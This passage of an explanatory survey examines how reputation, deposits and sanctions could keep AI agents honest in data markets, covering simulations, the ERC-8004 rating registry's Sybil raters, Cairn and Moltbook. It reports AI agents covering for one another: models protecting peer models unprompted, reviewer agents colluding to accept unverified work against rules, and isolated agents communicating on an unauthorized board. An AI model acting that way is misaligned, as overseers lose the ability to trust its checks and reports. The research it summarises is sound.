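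The check may work less well outside the simulation. A model as small as Qwen3-0.6B may be easy to mislead, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to mislead it. The model also had a fairly easy task, since it could read a deceptive post directly. If a seller calls a dirty file clean, a checker cannot detect the lie from the statement alone.

A real market would not divide neatly into good and bad agents either, since many sellers might describe their own files accurately but exaggerate a rival's faults. The simulation also leaves out disposable accounts. Every new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, so an owner with ten Sybil accounts could trigger ten checks before any of them had a bad record.

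Reporting was voluntary, so many violations may never have reached the platform. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to occasionally review another agent chosen at random, or paying a small bonus for reports that pass a check. They also suggest trusting a report against a direct rival less than one against an agent in another line of business.

### A deposit on every report

A platform can also punish false reports without removing the reporter. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that an agent put down a deposit with each report and lose it if the platform rejects the report. The system is meant for robots and other physical agents that might collude. A successful reporter earns a reward only if it reports before the damage is done, so it cannot profit from the collusion and then collect the reward too.

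Suppose a false report gains the accuser *g* if it succeeds in removing a rival, plus a reward *R*, and the check wrongly upholds it with probability *f*. The report is unprofitable if the deposit exceeds

*f*(*g* + *R*) / (1 − *f*).

If *g* is 5, *R* is 3 and *f* is 0.1, any deposit above about 0.89 is enough to deter a false report. An honest reporter whose accusations the check upholds six times in ten would still gain about 1.4 per report on average. Without the reward, a deposit of about 0.56 would deter the false report, but the honest reporter would lose about 0.22 per report on average. So the deposit works best with a reward, unless the check is very accurate.

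The platform in *Breaking the Secret* judges a report by checking whether the accused agents later behave as the report predicts. This works better for a continuing conspiracy than for a single lie. If a seller lies about one file and then stops, an honest buyer that reported the lie could lose its deposit.

### Which models join and pay for sanctions

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the platform carries out the penalties. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether language-model agents would choose to be subject to sanctions and pay for them. The offence was failing to contribute to a shared fund, so the results provide little direct evidence about lying.

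Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to give to its group's fund, which grew by 60 per cent before being divided equally among the group. If all seven were in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it gave. In the group with sanctions, each member had another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

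The table compares the models with people in an earlier, similar experiment. The models in the bottom five rows are reasoning models. Free riders are agents that gave 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
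| GPT-4o | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-mini | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Llama's agents gave about 17 rewards for every punishment and contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 people contributed. Rewards can evidently support cooperation, but they are an expensive way to encourage honesty in a market, because someone has to pay for every honest claim, whereas a credible penalty has to be carried out only when an agent lies.

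The reasoning models were more inclined to free-ride. An o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff when the group could not enforce cooperation. This reasoning is correct for a single round, but agents that follow it will not fund enforcement either. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested these models between January and March 2025, with only one run each for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort. Newer reasoning models may behave differently.

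In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the option to punish did not increase cooperation, and agents that contributed more received more punishment. People sometimes punish cooperators too, often in revenge, but these agents hardly ever retaliated. A punished agent was about as likely as any other to punish someone in the next round.

Agents may be more willing to punish when they watch a dispute from outside. *Outraged AI* (2025) had language models observe one player dividing money with another, and let them pay to punish an unfair division. The models judged 60 such cases, with ten different prices for punishing. According to the paper's title, the models put emotion ahead of cost when enforcing fairness. But willingness to punish would help in a data market only if the observer could tell which seller had lied.

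### Whether copies of a model spare each other

If many agents in a market are copies of one model, they might overlook each other's offences without agreeing to do so. Ye and Steinhardt's agents all used the same base model, and many still reported each other. However, their instructions did not specify which model their rivals used.

Models can favor one another in other situations too. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to, especially one that had been cooperative.

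Knowing that a copy of itself is responsible seems to have little effect on how a model judges bad behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which Claude graded records of unacceptable behaviour. It was told either that another instance of Claude had produced them or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude, but by only about 0.1 points out of 10, which would rarely change a verdict outside borderline cases.

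Models are much more lenient when they judge their own recent actions. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same actions in different positions in a conversation. In one coding test, models were five times as likely to approve a dangerous change when it appeared as their own earlier output as when a user presented it in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not produce this effect. A platform can therefore avoid much of the problem by giving each check to a fresh instance that sees only the evidence, even if it runs on the same model.

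Repeated dealings between reviewers create a different kind of leniency. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's work and were allowed to accept it only after seeing a complete log. The logs were too long to fit in the agents' messages, so the rule required them to reject all the work. But agents earned points for correct verdicts, and the work was usually sound, so they earned more points by accepting it. After a while, both agents in a pair would accept each other's work without the log.

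Cahyono then told pairs with this habit that the rewards had stopped. They still accepted each other's unverified work in 56 per cent of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fining each unverified acceptance 10 points and explaining why reduced the rate to 19 per cent with GPT-6-Luna, but only to 86 per cent with Gemini and 82 per cent with DeepSeek.

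The habit did not depend on the agents being copies. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer running a different model and kept paying rewards, the pair went back to accepting each other's unverified work within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Without rewards, the newcomers always rejected unverified work, but the remaining agents often kept accepting it. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit in every pair. A market that finds two reviewers waiving its rules should therefore erase both reviewers' memories rather than replace one reviewer.

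When Cahyono made room for complete logs and planted faulty work, agents with the habit accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they were not covering up bad work. They had mostly stopped following a rule that made their task impossible, and the problem ended once they had a rule they could follow. Reviewers that gain sales by approving a partner's dirty files would have a stronger reason to continue.

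Training can also reduce this habit. *PROVE* (2026) trained a model with rewards based on verified evidence, then tested pairs of agents in the same kind of game. Acceptance without the log nearly disappeared over ten rounds, although training had covered only six. The training did not noticeably change how well the model did its tasks. Of 400 tasks, the trained model solved 24 that the original failed and failed 26 that the original solved.

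## Ratings on deployed platforms for people and for AI agents

Ye and Steinhardt knew which of their agents were bad because they had made them that way. The operator of a real market doesn't know which participants are bad and has to rely on ratings from traders with interests of their own. Marketplaces for people have used such ratings since the 1990s. Their records show that raters withhold complaints and that ratings become more generous over the years.

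### Why eBay's buyers kept quiet

At first, eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other, and each side could see the other's rating before giving its own. A seller could therefore wait for the buyer's rating and retaliate if it was bad. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, found that such reciprocity distorts which ratings people give and the information they contain, which hampers trust and trade.

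Suppose a buyer receives a broken camera and would pay $1 to warn others. If the seller retaliates half the time with a bad rating that costs the buyer $5 in later deals, the warning costs the buyer $2.50 on average. The buyer therefore says nothing, and the seller's record looks as if the camera had worked. Fear of retaliation thus lowers *d* in the deterrence condition, even when every buyer notices the fault.

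Bolton and colleagues found in laboratory experiments that changing how ratings flow through such a system can make them more accurate and increase both trust and efficient trade. For example, a platform can hide both ratings until both sides have rated or a deadline has passed, so that a seller cannot answer a complaint with a bad rating. A seller that knows the camera was broken may still give the buyer a bad rating before seeing the complaint.

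eBay made its ratings more one-sided instead. In 2007 it added detailed scores that only buyers gave and that sellers saw only as averages, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Buyers could then complain more safely. But sellers lost a way to warn each other about a buyer who demands a refund under threat of a bad review.

### Why average ratings rise

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers became substantially more positive over time in five online marketplaces. Some of this may reflect better service, but an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas and Horton), attributed at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards.

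Their explanation assumes that giving bad feedback is unpleasant or risky for the rater, and that future customers decide what counts as bad. Suppose most sellers average 4.5 stars. Customers then read a 4 as a warning, so a rater with a minor complaint gives a 5 to avoid trouble. The average rises to 4.8, a 4 looks even worse, and the next rater has more reason to give a 5. The marketplace later introduced a new feedback system that tested this explanation. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public.

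Ratings can be informative even when averages are high. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, ratings predict a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy depends on how differently buyers rate good and bad sellers. Suppose the two types are equally common, and good sellers draw complaints on 2 per cent of sales and bad ones on 20 per cent. A buyer who distrusts any seller with three or more complaints in 25 sales will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If buyers become more lenient and bad sellers draw complaints on only 5 per cent of sales, even the best cut-off classifies only about 66 per cent of sellers correctly.

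Sellers can also earn good ratings by charging low prices. *Harvesting Ratings* models buyers who rate value for money, and finds that a low-quality newcomer may charge little at first to collect good ratings. A data seller could likewise build up ratings by selling $5 files before offering one for $500, unless the market weights ratings by price.

### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard that Kang and Diponegoro singled out, puts ratings of AI agents on a public blockchain. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and rating event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the standard's launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May.

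The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with the agent's name, description and services. Owners can transfer these tokens. Ratings are tied to the token's number, so whoever buys a well-rated token gets its ratings too.

The reputation registry stores each rating as a number, with up to two free-text tags to show what the number measures. A rater can also link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. The registry blocks an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating the agent, but any other account can, even one that has never dealt with it.

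The validation registry is meant to hold verdicts from independent checkers, who might rerun a job with their own money at stake. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains, so ratings were the only evidence of conduct in these registries.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
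| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most registrations were placeholders, and many placeholders had ratings. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no registration file, so users could not contact them through the registry. It is unclear what service those ratings could describe.

The public record also exposes buyers to retaliation, which was eBay's original problem. Everyone can see which account gave each rating, so a seller can respond to a complaint by giving the buyer's agent a bad rating, if that agent is registered.

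### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for relying on an average rating and found that the registry met none of them. One is commensurability, which means that the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. The standard deliberately leaves the scale open, so raters have used the same field for marks out of 5 or 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Filtering by tag does not solve this. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 but ranged from 3 to 100, because some raters marked out of 5 and others out of 100.

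A score must also be robust, so that a few hostile ratings cannot move it wherever they like. The registry's own summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number, positive or negative. To move an agent with *n* ratings from an average of *A* to a target of *T*, an attacker needs a single rating of

(*n* + 1)*T* − *nA*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero.

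Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this attack but not a slower one that uses ratings of 100. An agent with two ratings that average 85 can reach an average of 90 with one extra rating of 100. In the ratings that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and 68 to 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

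Groundedness requires each rating to reflect a real, verifiable interaction. On each blockchain, between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Because raters might have paid without attaching proof, Xiong and colleagues searched the Base blockchain for the kind of payment agents typically make. Only 6.2 per cent of raters on Base had ever made such a payment to anyone.

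The last condition, economic soundness, is that manipulating a score should cost more than it can bring in. The median fee for posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base, and one rating could move the median agent past 90. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee. Past income is only a rough guide to what a fake rating could bring in, but the fee is too small to deter anyone who expects even one extra sale.

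### How the study identified Sybil raters

A new blockchain account usually needs a little money to pay its first fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each rater's account, then who first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged raters who shared a source as one coordinated group. They also linked groups across the three blockchains, and ignored sources that were programs rather than ordinary accounts.

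| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some groups of accounts look very much like fake customers. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a program. Each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. The flagging rule would miss this group because the money came through a program. Missing such groups could make the percentages too low.

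Other groups were clearly coordinated but had a less obvious purpose. On BSC, 20 accounts that shared a funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings there. Nearly three-quarters of the group's ratings gave a score of 70, which does little to promote anyone. Among BSC agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had lowered the median agent's score by 9.1 points. On Ethereum, flagged ratings had raised it by 11 points, and by 15.9 among agents that offered a service. The Ethereum pattern therefore fits paid or self-serving praise much better than the BSC pattern does.

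### How far the flagging could be wrong

Two accounts with the same funder may have different owners. A cryptocurrency exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one ordinary account, and a platform may give its users their first funds. Xiong and colleagues give no error rate for their rule and describe no step that removes exchanges. Tracing the money back through several senders increases the risk of wrongly linking unrelated accounts, because they are more likely to share a source somewhere along the chain.

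Wrongly flagging independent raters could greatly inflate the estimated share of Sybils. Suppose the rule catches 95 per cent of Sybil accounts but also flags half of all independent raters. Then only about 52 per cent of raters on Ethereum would be Sybils, even though the rule flagged 73.5 per cent. On Base, the same error rates would imply that about 90 per cent of raters were Sybils, so the conclusion there is less sensitive to this mistake.

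The ratings with proof of payment are a further reason for caution. On Base, the rule flagged 92.6 per cent of them, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude from this that the proofs are worthless, since raters can write anything in that field. But 669 of the proofs contained a payment code, and all but one of the codes matched a payment into the same escrow account, which holds buyers' money until a job is done. At least 612 of these ratings came from flagged raters. The raters' owners may have paid themselves or copied codes from the public record, or the rule may have flagged real customers of one platform.

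Evidence that does not depend on the funding rule also supports the study's main conclusion. At the end of November 2026, a live counter by the data company ASPERN showed 911,582 ratings of agents, 34 per cent of them from ten accounts. Of the 236,802 rated agents, 92 per cent had exactly one rater. ASPERN does not say which registries these ratings came from, but an average based on one rater is easy to fake and is weak evidence about the agent even if the rating is honest.

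### Repairs, and changes to the standard

Changes to the standard before its launch introduced some of these weaknesses. An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to authorise each rater in advance. The *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* shows that the January 2026 version allowed positive and negative values of almost any size. The deployed registry also requires no authorisation.

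When buyers needed a seller's authorisation to leave a rating, the seller could approve its own fake buyers and refuse customers that seemed likely to complain. Dropping this requirement made honest complaints easier, but also let strangers who had bought nothing leave ratings.

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the standard's proposers and recommended six changes. The registry should test whether an agent is live, and give inactive agents no reputation. Each tag should have a fixed unit and range. The default score should be a median or a trimmed mean, and should limit each rater's influence, since one account on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Each rating should refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Raters should put more at stake when their ratings have more influence. The registry should also group raters by funder or verified identity, and limit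 each group's influence.

These repairs depend on each other. A median protects an agent only while honest raters outnumber fake ones. If an agent on Base has four honest ratings, five fake ones are enough to control the median, and they cost about 1.4 cents in total. Requiring a real payment raises the cost, but a seller that buys from itself gets most of the money back. If the platform takes 5 per cent, a hundred fake $1 purchases cost the seller $5 plus fees. Grouping raters by funder would catch careless attackers, but it would also flag some honest customers who use the same exchange, and a careful attacker could fund each account separately. The stake is the remedy most likely to deter a well-funded seller, although someone has to judge when to take it.

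The standard does not seem to include these repairs. In October 2026, *AgentValve* (2026) still called it a proposed standard and cited the same weaknesses. *AgentValve* would limit the influence of Sybil identities much as the max-flow score does. Two other agent standards entered Ethereum's repository as drafts that month, but according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026), they deal with group decisions and with how agents point to their skills, tasks and identities.

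Independent developers are building some of the missing parts. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one team describes a system in which agents lock up money before accepting work and lose it to the client if they fail. If there is a dispute, three reviewers compare the request with the result and decide by majority vote. The team had put this system on a test network, where no real money is at risk. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes penalties that stay with an agent's central identity when the agent drops its registration on one blockchain and links a new one. This would stop an agent from escaping its record by re-registering on that blockchain, but its owner could still escape the record by creating a new central identity.

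### Cairn: ratings with reasons attached

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm et al., 2026) presents Cairn, a rating service for the tools, data sources and other agents that an agent uses. An agent checks a seller's record before a deal and rates the seller afterwards. The rating is a score from 0 to 1 on a written scale, weighted by the strength of the evidence. It gets full weight if the rater used the seller's service and half if the rater only inspected it. Raters can add a description of the task, measurements, the type of failure and a written reason, which other agents can search and read.

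Cairn's score moves slowly when there is little evidence. A full-weight rating of *s* adds *s* to the good evidence, *G*, and 1 − *s* to the bad evidence, *B*. The published score is then

*C* · (1 + *G*) / (2 + *G* + *B*) + (1 − *C*) / 2,

where *C*, the confidence, is (*G* + *B*) / (*G* + *B* + 3). A seller with no ratings scores 0.5 with zero confidence. One rating of 0 lowers the score only to 0.458, so a lone slanderer can do little harm.

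Evidence loses half its weight every three days. Ten ratings of 0 bring a new seller's score down to 0.18, but if nobody rates the seller again, the score rises to 0.28 after three days and 0.44 after nine. A seller caught in one big lie could therefore recover most of its lost score in less than two weeks by waiting.

Fading also hurts honest sellers with few customers. If a seller makes one sale a week and always gets a perfect rating, its confidence score never rises above about 0.29. By default, Cairn doesn't recommend services that score below 0.3, so it would never recommend this seller. The setting suits tools that agents use many times a day better than it suits a market in large data files.

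### Cairn against liars, slanderers and colluders

Chard and colleagues simulated six kinds of agent and ran each test 100 times. Some agents always answered wrongly but rated others truthfully. The researchers call these agents liars, although the simulation does not represent what they believe. Slanderers gave everyone the lowest rating, while colluders praised their own group and gave everyone else zero. Other agents answered correctly at first and then always wrongly, like Sobel's opportunist.

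Slander and collusion did little damage while the dishonest raters were a minority. As slanderers approached half of the population, the system flagged nearly all honest agents as bad. It also failed to detect most colluders once they were the majority. Cairn is therefore only as safe as its control over new accounts. Raters need a key to submit ratings, but the simulation did not test an attacker that collects many keys. If nine in ten raters were Sybils, as the flagging suggests for Base, written reasons alone would not keep the score reliable.

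Avoiding badly rated agents also made it harder to identify them. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified the agents that always gave wrong answers almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 combines the share of bad agents caught with the share of flagged agents that are bad.) When agents chose well-rated partners more often but not always, F1 was 0.94. When they refused to deal with any agent rated below a cut-off, it fell to 0.07, because they stopped using the bad agents and so produced no new evidence against them. A market that excludes sellers therefore needs either occasional test purchases or a permanent record of exclusions.

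The agents that turned bad after a good start were easier to find. Cairn detected 95 per cent of them within the simulated period, and the rest when the researchers ran the simulation for longer. But once others avoided such an agent, its bad record faded and it won new customers, harming at least one of them before it was caught again.

The written reasons were more useful for finding good services than for avoiding bad ones. Chard and colleagues took tasks from Cairn's live records, which held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, and tested whether searching for each task found the service the agent had used. That service was among the first five results 72 per cent of the time for most services, but only 34 per cent of the time for services with mostly negative ratings. Complaints about a failure tend to resemble the original task less than accounts of success do. A buyer's agent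 should therefore look up a seller by name and not treat a search that returns no warnings as a good sign.

### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 27,269 agents and 137,485 posts over nine days early in the site's history. Votes on posts and comments add to an agent's "karma", which looks like a reputation score.

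Agents or people have openly manipulated these votes. Spinner and Illingworth's *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* describes a post titled "Agentic Karma farming", in which the poster predicted that it would reach the top and apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it. It had 26,729 upvotes and 124 downvotes, but nobody outside the platform can tell who cast them, so the count doesn't show how many agents were tricked. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, an account might belong to a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a person's script or a person. The site had also left its accounts' credentials exposed.

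The counts on Moltbook were unreliable even without manipulation. The Decoder reports that researchers found posts stuck at the top of the popular feed for more than 17 days, although the ranking is meant to favour new posts. By default, each agent visits every 30 minutes to read and react, so agents kept commenting on the same few posts. A fault also cancelled upvotes when a new vote came in. Nobody seems to have measured what share of Moltbook's votes were fake, and these faults would make that difficult.

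Chard and colleagues used Moltbook to test whether Cairn's written scale could do better. They took the 5,000 most active commenters and had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, score about three comments from each. The model placed 73 per cent of the agents above 0.65 and 10 per cent below 0.35. The scores barely correlated with upvotes (0.03) or karma (0.02). Median karma was 117 in the low group and 116 in the high group.

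A second model, Claude Sonnet, rescored 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first (correlation 0.85), differing most on comments of middling quality. Neither model checked whether the comments were true. The low group mostly showed poor reasoning, little effort and self-promotion, and seldom bad faith, so although the result shows that karma does not track quality, it does not show that Cairn can find liars. The test also used one judge chosen by the researchers, whereas a working market would have thousands of raters with their own interests.

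Raters with separate accounts may not be independent either. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board.
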